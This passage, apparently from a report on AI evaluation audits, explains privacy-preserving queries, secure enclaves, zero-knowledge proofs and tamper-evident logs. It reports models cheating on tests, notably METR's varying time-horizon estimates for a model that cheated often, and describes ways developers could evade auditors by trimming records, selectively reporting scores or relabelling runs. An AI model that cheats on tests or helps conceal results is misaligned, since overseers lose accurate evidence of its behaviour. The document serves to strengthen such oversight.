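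Repeated questions weaken the protection further. An auditor who could ask for the same count 100 times and average the answers would reduce the noise from 1.4 to 0.14. The ε values of separate answers add up, so the data owner sets a limit on the total, called the privacy budget. Rogers and colleagues built a service that enforces a strict budget on the results an analyst receives.

A fixed list of questions hides individual developers' results better than noise does. The auditor could agree with the developers on one set of questions per quarter, put them to the same participants and publish nothing about smaller groups. An outsider could still roughly estimate developer C's rate if C left between two quarters and the other developers' rates barely changed.

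Hiding C's rate from the auditor may also be unnecessary. A regulator can do little knowing only that one of four unnamed developers has a cheating rate of 5%. If the auditor may hold the individual figures in confidence, it can ask C about its result, and C needs protection only from its competitors and the public. Combined answers are more useful for questions about the whole industry, such as whether cheating in tests is becoming more common.

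### Trials on private data

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, and OpenMined tried the procedure on a private training dataset. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes a search for knowledge of biological agents in more than 200,000 documents. The evaluator could not read the documents and searched for relatively harmless stand-ins for dangerous agents: the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus and RSV, a common respiratory virus. The search program scored each document by how often a term appeared in it and how rare the term was elsewhere. EleutherAI reviewed the code, ran it, inspected the roughly 60 documents it flagged and released only a summary.

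The search for "subtilis" found 79% of the relevant documents, and 79% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The search for RSV found 60% of the relevant documents, but only 11% of those it flagged were relevant. The organisers could calculate these rates because they knew in advance which documents were relevant. An auditor who searches a developer's transcripts for signs of cheating won't know which transcripts contain it, and so can't tell an accurate count from one made up mostly of false alarms. OpenMined concluded that evaluators need to measure how well their method works before they send it to a remote dataset. It also suggested that a developer could release a few documents so that the evaluator can see what the search got wrong.

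The largest trial on company data came from the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, companies and civil-society groups formed after the 2019 terrorist attack on two mosques in New Zealand. When its leaders announced a project on recommendation algorithms, RNZ (2022) reported that the software would let researchers compare data across several companies. By November 2023, four outside researchers had sent queries to LinkedIn and the French video platform Dailymotion. The table draws on accounts by Wagh and colleagues and by OpenDP, which supplied the differential privacy software.

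| | LinkedIn | Dailymotion |
|---|---|---|
| Records | About 70 million, each the top post in one user's feed in one session | About 10 million video recommendations |
| Protection | Differential privacy, with a budget that LinkedIn set for each query | Staff approved every query by hand |
| A finding | Technology, finance and legal work appeared at two to three times their share of US jobs | The top 10% of videos received 75% of the main algorithm's recommendations |

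A case study on the British government's website, *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, states that differential privacy protected the queries at both platforms. The more detailed account by Wagh and colleagues contradicts this for Dailymotion, although it mentions a differentially private calculation on Dailymotion's data. The difference matters to an auditor because LinkedIn's method adds noise to the answers, while Dailymotion's leaves more to the judgement of the company's reviewers.

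The mock data also misled the researchers. LinkedIn's mock file was small, with values in a bell curve and few outliers, while the real data were lopsided, with many extreme values. Programs that had worked on the mock file had problems with the real data, and the researchers had to learn what those data looked like through repeated requests. Each extra request uses a reviewer's time and perhaps some of the privacy budget. Mock evaluation records should therefore include awkward cases, such as crashed runs, empty transcripts and tasks that the developer repeated after the grader changed.

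OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that LinkedIn's algorithm spreads content more evenly than Dailymotion's. On a scale from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (complete concentration), LinkedIn's AI ranker scored 0.31 and Dailymotion's main algorithm scored 0.68. But the LinkedIn records covered only the top post in each session, and the two companies had never agreed on a common schema, so some of the gap may come from differences in what each platform recorded. A comparison of AI developers would have the same problem if they did not first agree on a common schema.

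*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that the Dailymotion pilot spared the company and the researchers an extensive legal review because the researchers never saw the data.

Several AI developers have had some contact with the software. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among its partners, and credits Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Meta with early funding or support. Those ties give an auditor a reason to have someone else check the code, which is open to anyone. The evaluation in the title ran new tests on a Google model inside a secure enclave, a hardware-protected part of a computer, and did not use Google's records of earlier tests.

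The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, signed a research agreement with OpenMined, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). The two will use PySyft for evaluations in which the data, the model or the test questions must stay confidential, and the results will inform voluntary standards. NIST did not name any developers in the announcement, and the agreement does not require any company to open its records.

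### Working networks in medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) queries far more data through Sentinel, its system for monitoring the safety of medicines. Insurers and other health organisations keep their records behind their own firewalls. They run standard programs that a central office sends them and typically return summaries, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *Principles & Policies*. *What's Happening with Sentinel* reports that about 138.7 million people have records in the system that are still growing. More than 120 of Sentinel's drug studies since 2016 have contributed to FDA actions or discussions.

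*Stroke and Bleeding Risks With Non–Vitamin K Oral Anticoagulants* (Bradley, Simon and colleagues, 2026) used federated queries to compare three blood thinners in more than 173,000 patients under 65. The records came from four national commercial insurers and one state's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes. Patients on rivaroxaban had gastrointestinal bleeding at about 1.9 times the rate of patients on apixaban, and a similar risk of stroke. The four commercial insurers contributed to one result without pooling their customers' records.

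The researchers also based their rules for identifying strokes and bleeds from diagnosis codes on ones that earlier studies had checked. Between 88% and 97% of the cases that those earlier rules picked out were genuine, compared with 11% for RSV in the EleutherAI search. Before an auditor counts cheating across four companies, people should read a few hundred transcripts and compare their verdicts with the program's.

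Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023), in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, present a platform for testing models on private medical data that never leave the institution that holds them. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), MedPerf has since evaluated encrypted medical-imaging models inside an enclave.

The auditor's main difficulty is that an AI developer running a query about cheating is reporting on its own models, so it has a reason to distort the answer. Neither network faces this difficulty, because an insurer has little reason to distort an answer about another company's drug, and a hospital testing someone else's model has little to gain from a false score.

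### Altered data, refusals and changing records

A developer could run a different program from the one the auditor sent, or run the right program on a trimmed file. If C deletes half of its flagged runs, it reports 100 out of 3,900, a rate of about 2.6%, and the total does not look odd. After the EleutherAI trial, OpenMined left checking whether results are honest to future work, and Beers and Toner expect later versions of the software to guard against deleted logs and swapped models. An enclave can show which program ran, but to catch a trimmed file, the auditor needs the developer to have submitted a digital fingerprint of its records before learning the question.

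Simpler checks will catch careless errors and some dishonest ones. The query can return the number of runs per month, which the auditor can compare with the developer's computing logs. The auditor can also ask a question whose answer it already knows. For example, if an outside evaluator has tested the developer's systems and kept its own copy of the results, the developer's file should contain the same runs.

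Refusing a query is an easier way for a developer to avoid a bad answer. In every OpenMined deployment that Beers and Toner reviewed, the data owner could approve or deny any question. Each of Sentinel's partners similarly decides whether to return its results, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Protects Privacy & Security*. In the four-developer example, C has the worst result, so if C refuses, the mean falls from 2.75% to 2.00% and the industry looks better. An auditor should therefore publish how many developers refused, and name them if its terms allow.

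The developer also learns from the review what the auditor is looking for. If the program is designed to find one kind of cheating, the developer could relabel the runs that contain it before the program arrives. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside evaluators need privacy too, because without it their independence and their results are hard to trust. Trask and colleagues describe a partial remedy for code that runs in an enclave. The auditor can hide parts of its program if software confirms that those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

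Agreements can make it harder for developers to refuse auditors' queries. The developers could approve a library of standard queries in advance, accept a deadline for reviewing new ones, and explain any refusal in writing to an arbitrator with the technical knowledge to judge their reasons. Beers and Toner suggest legislation as a backstop for owners who still refuse.

A fixed library limits which analyses can be run. Sentinel's standard tools did not allow Bradley and colleagues to compare all three drugs in a single statistical model, as an earlier study had done, so they compared them in pairs. They repeated the earlier study with the pairwise method to check whether this mattered, and got materially the same findings. An auditor could use the standard library for routine questions and save the slower review for the few that need new code.

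Records also change between queries, even when everyone is honest. Suppose C begins to log each retry as a separate run, and its model attempts every task twice but cheats on at most one attempt per task. C would now report 200 flagged runs out of 8,000. Its rate would drop from 5% to 2.5%, and it would no longer be counted among developers above 2.5%, although its model behaves as before. Medical networks also have this problem. *A Regulatory Perspective on a UK Federated Data Network* attributes slow, inefficient studies to differences in data, quality and governance rules.

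Sentinel uses a common data model with numbered versions and publishes programs that check the quality of each partner's data. Researchers sometimes also have to translate between coding systems. The study by Bradley and colleagues ran from 2010 to 2022 and used two generations of diagnosis codes, so they mapped the old codes for strokes and bleeds onto the new ones.

AI developers change their tests and graders far more often than doctors change their medical codes, and there may be no table for translating between old and new versions. When a definition changes, the developer could apply both versions to the same runs for one quarter. Developer C would then report both 5% and 2.5%, and the auditor would know that the drop came from the change in logging.

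## Secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs

When a developer runs an auditor's query on its own machines, the auditor cannot tell whether the right program ran. A secure enclave lets the auditor check. The chip hides the enclave's contents from the machine's operator and can sign a statement, called an attestation, identifying exactly which software is running inside. Cryptographic proofs offer a similar check without special hardware, letting a developer show that a particular model produced a particular score while keeping the model secret.

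### How an enclave protects both sides

Suppose an auditor has a program that finds cheating in transcripts. The auditor wants to hide the program so that the developer cannot prepare for it, and the developer wants to hide the transcripts. Both can send their material to one enclave, which returns only the number of flagged runs. Trask and colleagues compare this to a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires could start an enclave with a short public program that takes both balances, outputs who is richer, deletes everything and shuts down.

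Neither millionaire should send a balance without evidence that the enclave is safe. Encrypted memory provides some of the protection. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. Every time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. An operator who removed the memory modules would find only scrambled data.

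The machine also measures the software by computing its hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one character of the input. Each layer of software, from the firmware up to the application, hashes the next layer before starting it, so the hashes cover everything that runs.

To make an attestation, the chip signs these fingerprints with a private key derived from its burned-in secrets. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone confirm the signature came from a genuine chip. The signed report also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started. The millionaires use that key to set up an encrypted connection that ends inside this enclave.

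A fingerprint does not reveal what the software does, so the parties need reproducible builds, in which the software's makers publish the source code and ensure that it compiles to an identical file every time. Anyone can then rebuild the software and compare fingerprints, so one honest person can expose a substituted program.

Before releasing any secrets, each party checks the attestation report for itself. The party supplies a random number that the report must include, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. It then checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the ones it expects.

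Attested software can still be unsafe. If it allows remote login, an administrator could change the program after the chip has signed the report, so secure set-ups disable remote login along with the keyboard and screen. The parties must also trust the manufacturer, because the chip's lowest-level firmware is closed and nobody else can rebuild it.

### From a stand-in model to a real one

OpenMined, the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) and staff from Anthropic tested a secure enclave for AI evaluation in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial, which used GPT-2, a small public model, in place of Anthropic's secret models and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset, in place of the institute's secret tests. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud with an NVIDIA H100 AI chip. Agreeing on the test and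 running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call, including 1 minute and 11 seconds of computing. Participants wanted something as simple as the lock icon that marks a secure website. Although neither organisation put a real secret into the enclave, the trial showed that two organisations could approve a computation together.

Google DeepMind piloted double-blind evaluations in 2026 with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models. In a double-blind evaluation, the evaluator cannot see the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and the developer cannot see the test. The evaluators were Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a non-profit that studies AI auditing. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the results in August.

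AVERI used prompts from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts before, and they covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's institute wrote its own secret prompts to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. Keeping prompts secret helps prevent contamination, in which test material ends up in a model's training data. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of contamination in about half of the 31 models it examined.

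The AVERI test ran on a Google Cloud machine with one 80 GB H100 GPU and an Intel processor that encrypts the main memory. The weights and prompts reached the machine over separate encrypted connections. Google could not see the prompts or responses, according to OpenMined, and the evaluators could not see the weights. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the model's outputs, which its own staff judged.

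The technical report by Trask and colleagues gives no score for Gemini, so outsiders can learn how the test ran but not how the model performed. It cites a computing overhead of under 5% for the enclave, but that figure comes from NVIDIA in 2023, not from the pilot.

The report also describes several gaps. Gemini needed some proprietary code that the team could not replace with open-source code in the time available, so AVERI could not inspect everything that ran, a limitation it knowingly accepted. Outsiders could not reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system because the build process uses private signing keys.

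The most important gap is that Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude, but here the cloud provider was also the developer from which AVERI wanted to hide its prompts. The 2024 trial separated these roles better because it used a Microsoft cloud and attestation services from Microsoft and NVIDIA, neither of which was a party to the test. Future auditors could ask for the same separation.

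Trask and colleagues found that people's time was the main bottleneck, as it had been in 2024, because lawyers had to write agreements and engineers had to review code. The parties could avoid repeating some of this work in later audits by reusing approved software and contracts.

Enclaves are also hard to scale to large models. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 H100s for its weights alone. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a research meeting held in May, describes current enclaves as generally unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Linking many enclaves would create new leaks, since the timing of messages between chips can reveal something about a model's design.

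An auditor who only wants to check existing records could avoid much of this difficulty. Transcripts are text, and a program that counts flagged runs needs little computing power and no access to the weights, unless the grader is itself a large model.

### Tying a score to a model

A score is more useful if it comes with evidence of which model earned it. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed a system that provides this evidence. The developer sends its encrypted model to an enclave, and the auditor sends encrypted test code and data. The enclave runs the test and publishes an attestation containing the result and the fingerprints of the model, code and data. A public log stores the attestations. Later, a user can connect to a model inside another enclave and receive evidence that the model's fingerprint matches the one in the log.

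Such a system would prevent honest mistakes like Anthropic's misattributed Claude Mythos Preview quotation, because an attested transcript includes the fingerprint of the model that generated it.

The prototype tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It used Amazon enclaves that run on ordinary processors, with no AI chip.

| | In the enclave | Similar processor, no enclave | AI chip, no enclave |
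|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and about eight minutes on the AI chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect that enclaves with AI chips could cut the overhead to about fivefold. That is still far above NVIDIA's 5%, and a published measurement from a real audit would help resolve the discrepancy.

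The enclave had too little memory for the full model, so the researchers compressed it, which probably explains part of the lower accuracy score. An enclave can attest that the compressed model came from the full one, but the two will not behave identically. If one developer submits a compressed model and a competitor submits a full one, the comparison can be unfair even if both scores are authentic.

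### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves, including interfering with memory and observing side effects such as timing. An attacker who extracts a chip's secret key could forge attestations as well as steal data. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that NVIDIA's documentation for the H100 excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks" from the protection it describes.

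That exclusion is especially serious in an audit. A cloud customer mostly worries about strangers, but a developer that hosts the enclave in its own data centre has physical access to the chip and an interest in the score. An auditor should therefore prefer a neutral host. This has little downside in principle, since the party that starts an enclave gains no special power except to switch it off.

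Known flaws in software and firmware are easier to handle. The attestation includes version numbers, so each party can refuse to send data to a machine that lacks the latest fixes. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers. A forger would then have to break all of them to fool an auditor who insisted on matching results. But a thief would need to break only one to steal the model or the test, so using more enclaves puts those secrets at greater risk.

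The workshop's participants discussed sealed enclosures that record tampering, sensors that monitor a chip's physical properties, and open-source hardware that outsiders could inspect for flaws. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) treats enclaves as one layer of defence, alongside physical safeguards and legal measures such as non-disclosure agreements. The parties can also make an enclave a less attractive target by limiting what it holds, for example to last quarter's transcripts rather than the weights of an unreleased model.

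### Proving a score with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that a model with certain secret weights gets a certain score on a given set of questions. The developer first submits a commitment, a digital fingerprint that ties the developer to those weights without revealing them.

The obvious way to check the score is to repeat the model's calculations, but this would require the weights. Proof systems avoid it by replacing a claim about a long list of numbers with a claim about one number at a random point. Take a list of two numbers, a and b, and the straight line through them:

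f(r) = (1 − r) × a + r × b

The line a + (b − a)r equals a when r = 0 and b when r = 1. If the true numbers are 4 and 9 but the developer claims 4 and 7, the true line is 4 + 5r and the false one is 4 + 3r, and they meet only at r = 0. If the auditor picks r at random from p possible values, the false claim has a 1 in p chance of passing. For a list of 2^n numbers, a similar formula uses n random values, and a false claim has at most an n/p chance of passing.

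The auditor does not know the true line, so it needs another way to check the value at r. Each layer of a model is computed from the previous one by known arithmetic, so the developer can reduce a claim about one layer to claims about the layer before it and the weights. Repeating this leaves only claims about the test questions, which the auditor knows, and the weights, which the auditor checks against the commitment. These checks take far less work than running the model. The values at random points reveal a little about the weights, so a zero-knowledge proof also hides those values with random masks.

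*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) turns this into an audit. The auditor chooses what to measure and the range of acceptable values, and the developer commits to the model. The auditor chooses the test data only after this commitment, so the developer cannot tune the model to them. The developer then runs the model on the data and proves the resulting value. The order matters because, as *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) warns, a result validly proved on test data that the developer knew in advance may not hold on fresh data.

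In the standard version of that audit, the value is a loss, which measures how well the model predicts a given text. A loss can answer some questions, such as whether extra training on medical text improved a model's grasp of it. The standard version does not cover a test in which an agent writes code, runs it and tries again, because the proof would have to include every token the model produced as well as the behaviour of the tools and the grader.

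### What proofs cost now

Generating proofs has become much faster in two years. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) gave the first end-to-end demonstration of evaluation proofs that worked for many kinds of model. Its proof for a language model with 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) and covered a single token. A later system, zkLLM, needs 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

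*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes two newer systems. Solberg's own system, also called Sable, proves the output of open models with about 32 billion parameters. Anthropic's FlashProve handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses about 16 billion of them for each token.

| System | Parameters | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds for one token | Yes |
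| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run of the model | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |

These times come from different hardware and cover different work. Liang and colleagues benchmarked a model's operations separately on synthetic data and added up the results, without timing a complete proof. By default, FlashProve checks only one token, the most likely to come next after a given text. That could suit a multiple-choice test with one-letter answers, but not a long reply.

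Sable's proofs cover whole replies but lack masking to hide the model's weights. Solberg estimates that a secret model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so he recommends Sable for open models. Each proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and a proof covering 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents. An auditor could afford a test with 1,000 questions of that length, which would cost $64 and keep one chip busy for about 26 hours.

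Proofs are less practical for agentic tests. At Sable's price per token, proving a single 100-million-token attempt at one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks would cost about $1,560 and take one chip 26 days. The actual cost would be higher, because the cost per token rises with the length of the text and Sable's longest proof covers 16,384 tokens. Frontier models are also much larger than 32 billion parameters.

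Proofs usually apply to a modified copy of the model, because proof systems need exact whole numbers and companies run models with floating-point arithmetic, in which the result can depend on the order of the sums. Sable's whole-number version of one model chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. The effect on scores can be small. For two other models, the whole-number version came within 1.7 points of the original on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) aims to prove responses from models as companies run them. In one version, a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds, and the argument that this version reveals nothing about the weights is unfinished.

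Auditors could save money by accepting weaker evidence. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a scheme in which the developer commits to every intermediate value and then reveals those along a path through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds for the same 7-billion-parameter model. But the developer has to reveal some weights, and each check covers only part of the calculation.

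### Calculations across rivals

Secure multi-party computation lets rivals calculate a joint answer without trusting a chip manufacturer. The three servers that added up flagged runs in the federated query used a simple form of it. Adding such random-looking pieces is cheap, but multiplying them is harder. Suppose two servers hold 5 as 2 + 3 and 4 as 1 + 3:

5 × 4 = (2 + 3) × (1 + 3) = 2×1 + 2×3 + 3×1 + 3×3 = 20

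The first server holds 2 and 1, so it can calculate 2×1. The second holds 3 and 3, so it can calculate 3×3. Each of the two middle terms multiplies a number from one server by a number from the other, so the servers have to exchange disguised messages. Comparing two secret numbers takes many such steps. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reports that running a language model this way adds significant overhead, much of it from communication.

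A query about results needs far less computation than a new test of a model. To count how many of the four developers in the federated query have a cheating rate above 2.5%, the servers would need only four secret numbers and four comparisons, and no server would learn which two developers exceeded that rate.

The calculation cannot stop a developer from entering a false rate. Developer C, whose rate is 5%, could enter 2%, and the servers would return one instead of two. To prevent this, the developers could first commit to their records and then prove that each rate follows from them.

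### What an attested score leaves open

| | Attested run in an enclave | Zero-knowledge proof | Secure multi-party computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it establishes | This model, code and test data gave this result | The committed model gave this result on these inputs | The answer follows from the inputs supplied |
| What the auditor must trust | The chip manufacturer and whoever verifies the attestation | The mathematics and the software that implements it | That the servers do not pool their pieces |
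| Main limit today | The size of the model, and people's time | Cost for large models and long tests | Cost of anything beyond simple sums |

Attestation confirms that the stated code produced a score, but the code can still be wrong. If OpenAI had run its misconfigured HealthBench test of GPT-6 Astra in an enclave, the enclave would have signed the faulty score. It would also have recorded the fingerprint of the faulty set-up, so an auditor could later have shown exactly what ran.

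A developer may use a different model from the one that earned the score. South and colleagues suggest random challenges, in which a user or auditor picks a past reply and the developer must prove that the model it committed to wrote it. If a developer secretly used another model for 5% of replies, 60 random challenges would expose it about 95% of the time, since the chance of all 60 missing is 0.95^60, or roughly 5%. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, proving which version is running appears feasible with current methods, and Anthropic has committed to a prototype that signs outputs so that others can trace them to specific weights. To cover models that developers use in-house before release, an auditor would also need to sample internal traffic.

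A proof also cannot show that elicitation was adequate. An enclave can attest to a test with poor prompts, no tools and a single attempt just as it can to a thorough one. Auditors who choose the prompts, as AVERI did, control part of the elicitation, but they may know less than the developer about how to get the best performance from the model. They could ask the developer for its strongest set-up and compare the result with the developer's own highest score.

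A developer could also run many tests and publish only the best result. Trask and colleagues cite a study finding that one company tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, before publishing the top scorer. Even if an enclave had attested to all 27 results, readers would still have seen only the one the company published.

Attestation also has to happen during the test, so it cannot authenticate records that developers already hold. Zero-knowledge proofs are more flexible. In the method of South and colleagues, proving what a model did is a separate step from running it, so a developer that kept the weights and inputs could prove an old result months later, if the model is small enough. Another option is to re-run a sample of old prompts on the stored model and compare the outputs with the transcripts. Adding numbers in a different order can change a word of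 the output, and one changed word can alter everything after it, so an honest transcript may not match exactly. The auditor would have to measure how often honest re-runs diverge before treating a mismatch as evidence of tampering.

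## Checking that disclosed results are complete and unaltered

A developer that publishes only its most favorable results can mislead readers even if every published score is authentic and correct. An auditor can catch this only by finding out about tests that the developer ran but did not report.

### The best of 27 scores

The best-documented case of selective disclosure comes from the Chatbot Arena ranking, where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about two million of these contests and found that the organisers let some companies enter several unannounced versions of a model and publish only their preferred version's score. Meta had 27 such versions on the main ranking in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, and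 16 more on a ranking for models that handle images. Google had 10 on the main ranking, and the start-up Reka had one.

Several members of the team work at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, so they have a commercial interest in the finding. The statistical problem exists regardless, and they demonstrated it by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models from other companies or teams ranked between them. A developer that published only the higher score would have gained 17 points by luck.

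The size of the effect depends on how many versions a company enters. The margin of error for the identical copies was about 21 points either way. If that is a 95% interval, the standard deviation of the noise is about 11 points. The table shows how far, on average, the highest score exceeds the true one when all the versions are equally good.

| Versions entered | Excess in standard deviations | Excess in Arena points |
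|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 22 |

Meta's 27 private versions probably differed in quality, so choosing the top scorer would partly have meant choosing a better model. Outsiders can't tell how much of the winning score was luck, because Singh and colleagues could count the versions but could not see their scores. An auditor could estimate this from all 27 scores or, without them, ask for the chosen version to be tested again with new votes and for that score to be reported whatever it turned out to be. The new score would not include the luck that helped the version win the first time.

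Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each company to a few versions at once, such as three. Based on the figures above, a limit of three would still leave a bonus of about nine points, so publishing every score matters more.

On tests of dangerous capabilities, developers instead have an incentive to report their lowest score. A developer can be obliged to add safeguards or delay a release if its model scores high on a hacking test. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 hacking tasks, and the developer's rules require extra safeguards above 45%. The standard deviation of the score is 5 points. If the developer runs the test 27 times, the lowest score will average about 40%, well below the threshold.

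Disclosed results can be biased without any intent to deceive. If staff rerun a test after a surprisingly high score but accept a reassuringly low one, the results will skew low. A developer can also get a low score by putting less effort into eliciting the model's capabilities.

### Registering tests before they run

Pre-registration, which means writing a test plan before testing starts, makes it harder for a developer to choose among results after seeing them. The developer should give the auditor a dated copy of the plan that lists the tests, model versions, number of attempts, computing budget and scoring rules. The plan should also state which results would lead to which risk rating. The auditor can then ask about anything in the plan that is missing from the results.

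Scoring rules belong in the plan because they can change a result as much as a hidden run can. When METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at a 50% success rate, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave about 11 hours, discarding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR published all three figures and considered none of them a robust measurement. Without a standing rule, an evaluator could have reported only the figure it preferred. METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure.

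A developer gets full credit on one criterion of the STREAM reporting standard only if it says whether it registered in advance, publicly or with a credible third party, what evidence would overturn its conclusions. McCaslin and colleagues included this to stop developers from changing the threshold once they know the score. The model reports that Reed and colleagues examined did not state what evidence would overturn their conclusions.

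Outside researchers can register a test before the models it will cover are released. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes this as a way to prevent *p*-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. The researchers first tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models. On March 25, 2026, they registered the final protocol and a rule for choosing future models: mid-tier conversational models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, released after that date and listed on a particular marketplace, excluding small and special-purpose versions. They ran the main test on the first model to qualify, Grok 4.20, and used five later ones to check whether the result held. Because the rule picked the models, the researchers could not drop one whose result they disliked.

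A developer could write a similar rule for its own unreleased models, such as "every version that staff use in-house, and the release candidate". No public account describes a frontier developer doing so.

Registration has two weaknesses. A developer could secretly run a test, see the result and then register the test as if it were new. Developers will also often have good reasons to depart from a plan. OpenAI built its second set of hacking tasks for GPT-6 Astra after the model scored 100% on the first, and a strict plan would have discouraged that. The auditor should allow additions if each one is dated and the original tests stay on the list.

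### Lodging a fingerprint of each record

A plan does not stop a developer from altering a result after the test. For that, the developer can lodge a commitment to each evaluation record as soon as the record exists. The steps are:

1. When a run ends, the testing software puts the model version, settings, transcripts and scores in one file and adds a long random number.
2. It computes the file's hash and sends only the hash to the auditor, who notes the time.
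3. Months later, the auditor asks for the file, computes the hash again and compares the two. A mismatch means that someone has altered the record.

Hashing a random number along with the file keeps the file's contents secret. Without the random number, a rival who obtained the hash of a file containing only a whole-number score from 0 to 100 could hash all 101 possible scores and see which one matched.

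Developers run so many tests that it is easier to store the hashes in a tree. The software pairs them up, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. The developer deposits only the root. To prove that record 3 of 8 is in the tree, it supplies the record and the hashes of record 4, the pair 1–2 and the group 5–8. The auditor uses these to recompute the root. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's log unchanged. Browsers and websites already use public logs of this type to detect fraudulent security certificates. *Right to History* (2026) cites research in which a log of 80 million events needed a proof of only 3 kilobytes.

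The root hash of the developer's log has to be stored somewhere the developer can't change it. *AuditWeave* (2026) describes software that links records in a chain so that changes can be detected, but whoever controls the storage could change one record and then recompute the whole chain. Publishing the latest hash through an independent service would prevent this, and the project lists that as future work. If there are several auditors, they should also compare the root hashes they receive, in case the developer is keeping a different log for each.

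Commitments still allow honest corrections. When OpenAI revised its HealthBench scores for Astra, it could have added a new record and kept the old one, so that an auditor could see both records and the reason for the change.

Auditors also cannot use them to detect a run that the developer never lodged. The testing software could make runs harder to hide by lodging one entry when a run starts and another when it ends. An abandoned run would then have a start entry but no end entry, and the developer would have to decide, before knowing a run's result, whether to lodge it. Staff could still bypass the software. An enclave has the same limit, because it can only attest to runs that take place inside it.

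Proposals to use such logs for AI work are recent. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends one for agencies that use AI to assess grant applications, so that applicants could later check that the agency assessed the right file with the approved model. No frontier developer is publicly known to file commitments to its evaluation records with an outside party.

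### Comparing results with a log of computing jobs

To find a test that the developer neither registered nor submitted, an auditor needs a record kept for another purpose. Every evaluation uses computing power, and the software that allocates a company's chips normally logs each job's start time, length and user account. The auditor can pick jobs at random from this log and ask for the disclosed result that matches each one.

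Auditors can look for omitted results by starting from the evaluation jobs and checking that each one's results were disclosed. Starting from the disclosed results and looking for the jobs that produced them would expose invented results but not omitted ones. Financial auditors likewise trace deliveries and receipts forward into the accounts to look for missing entries.

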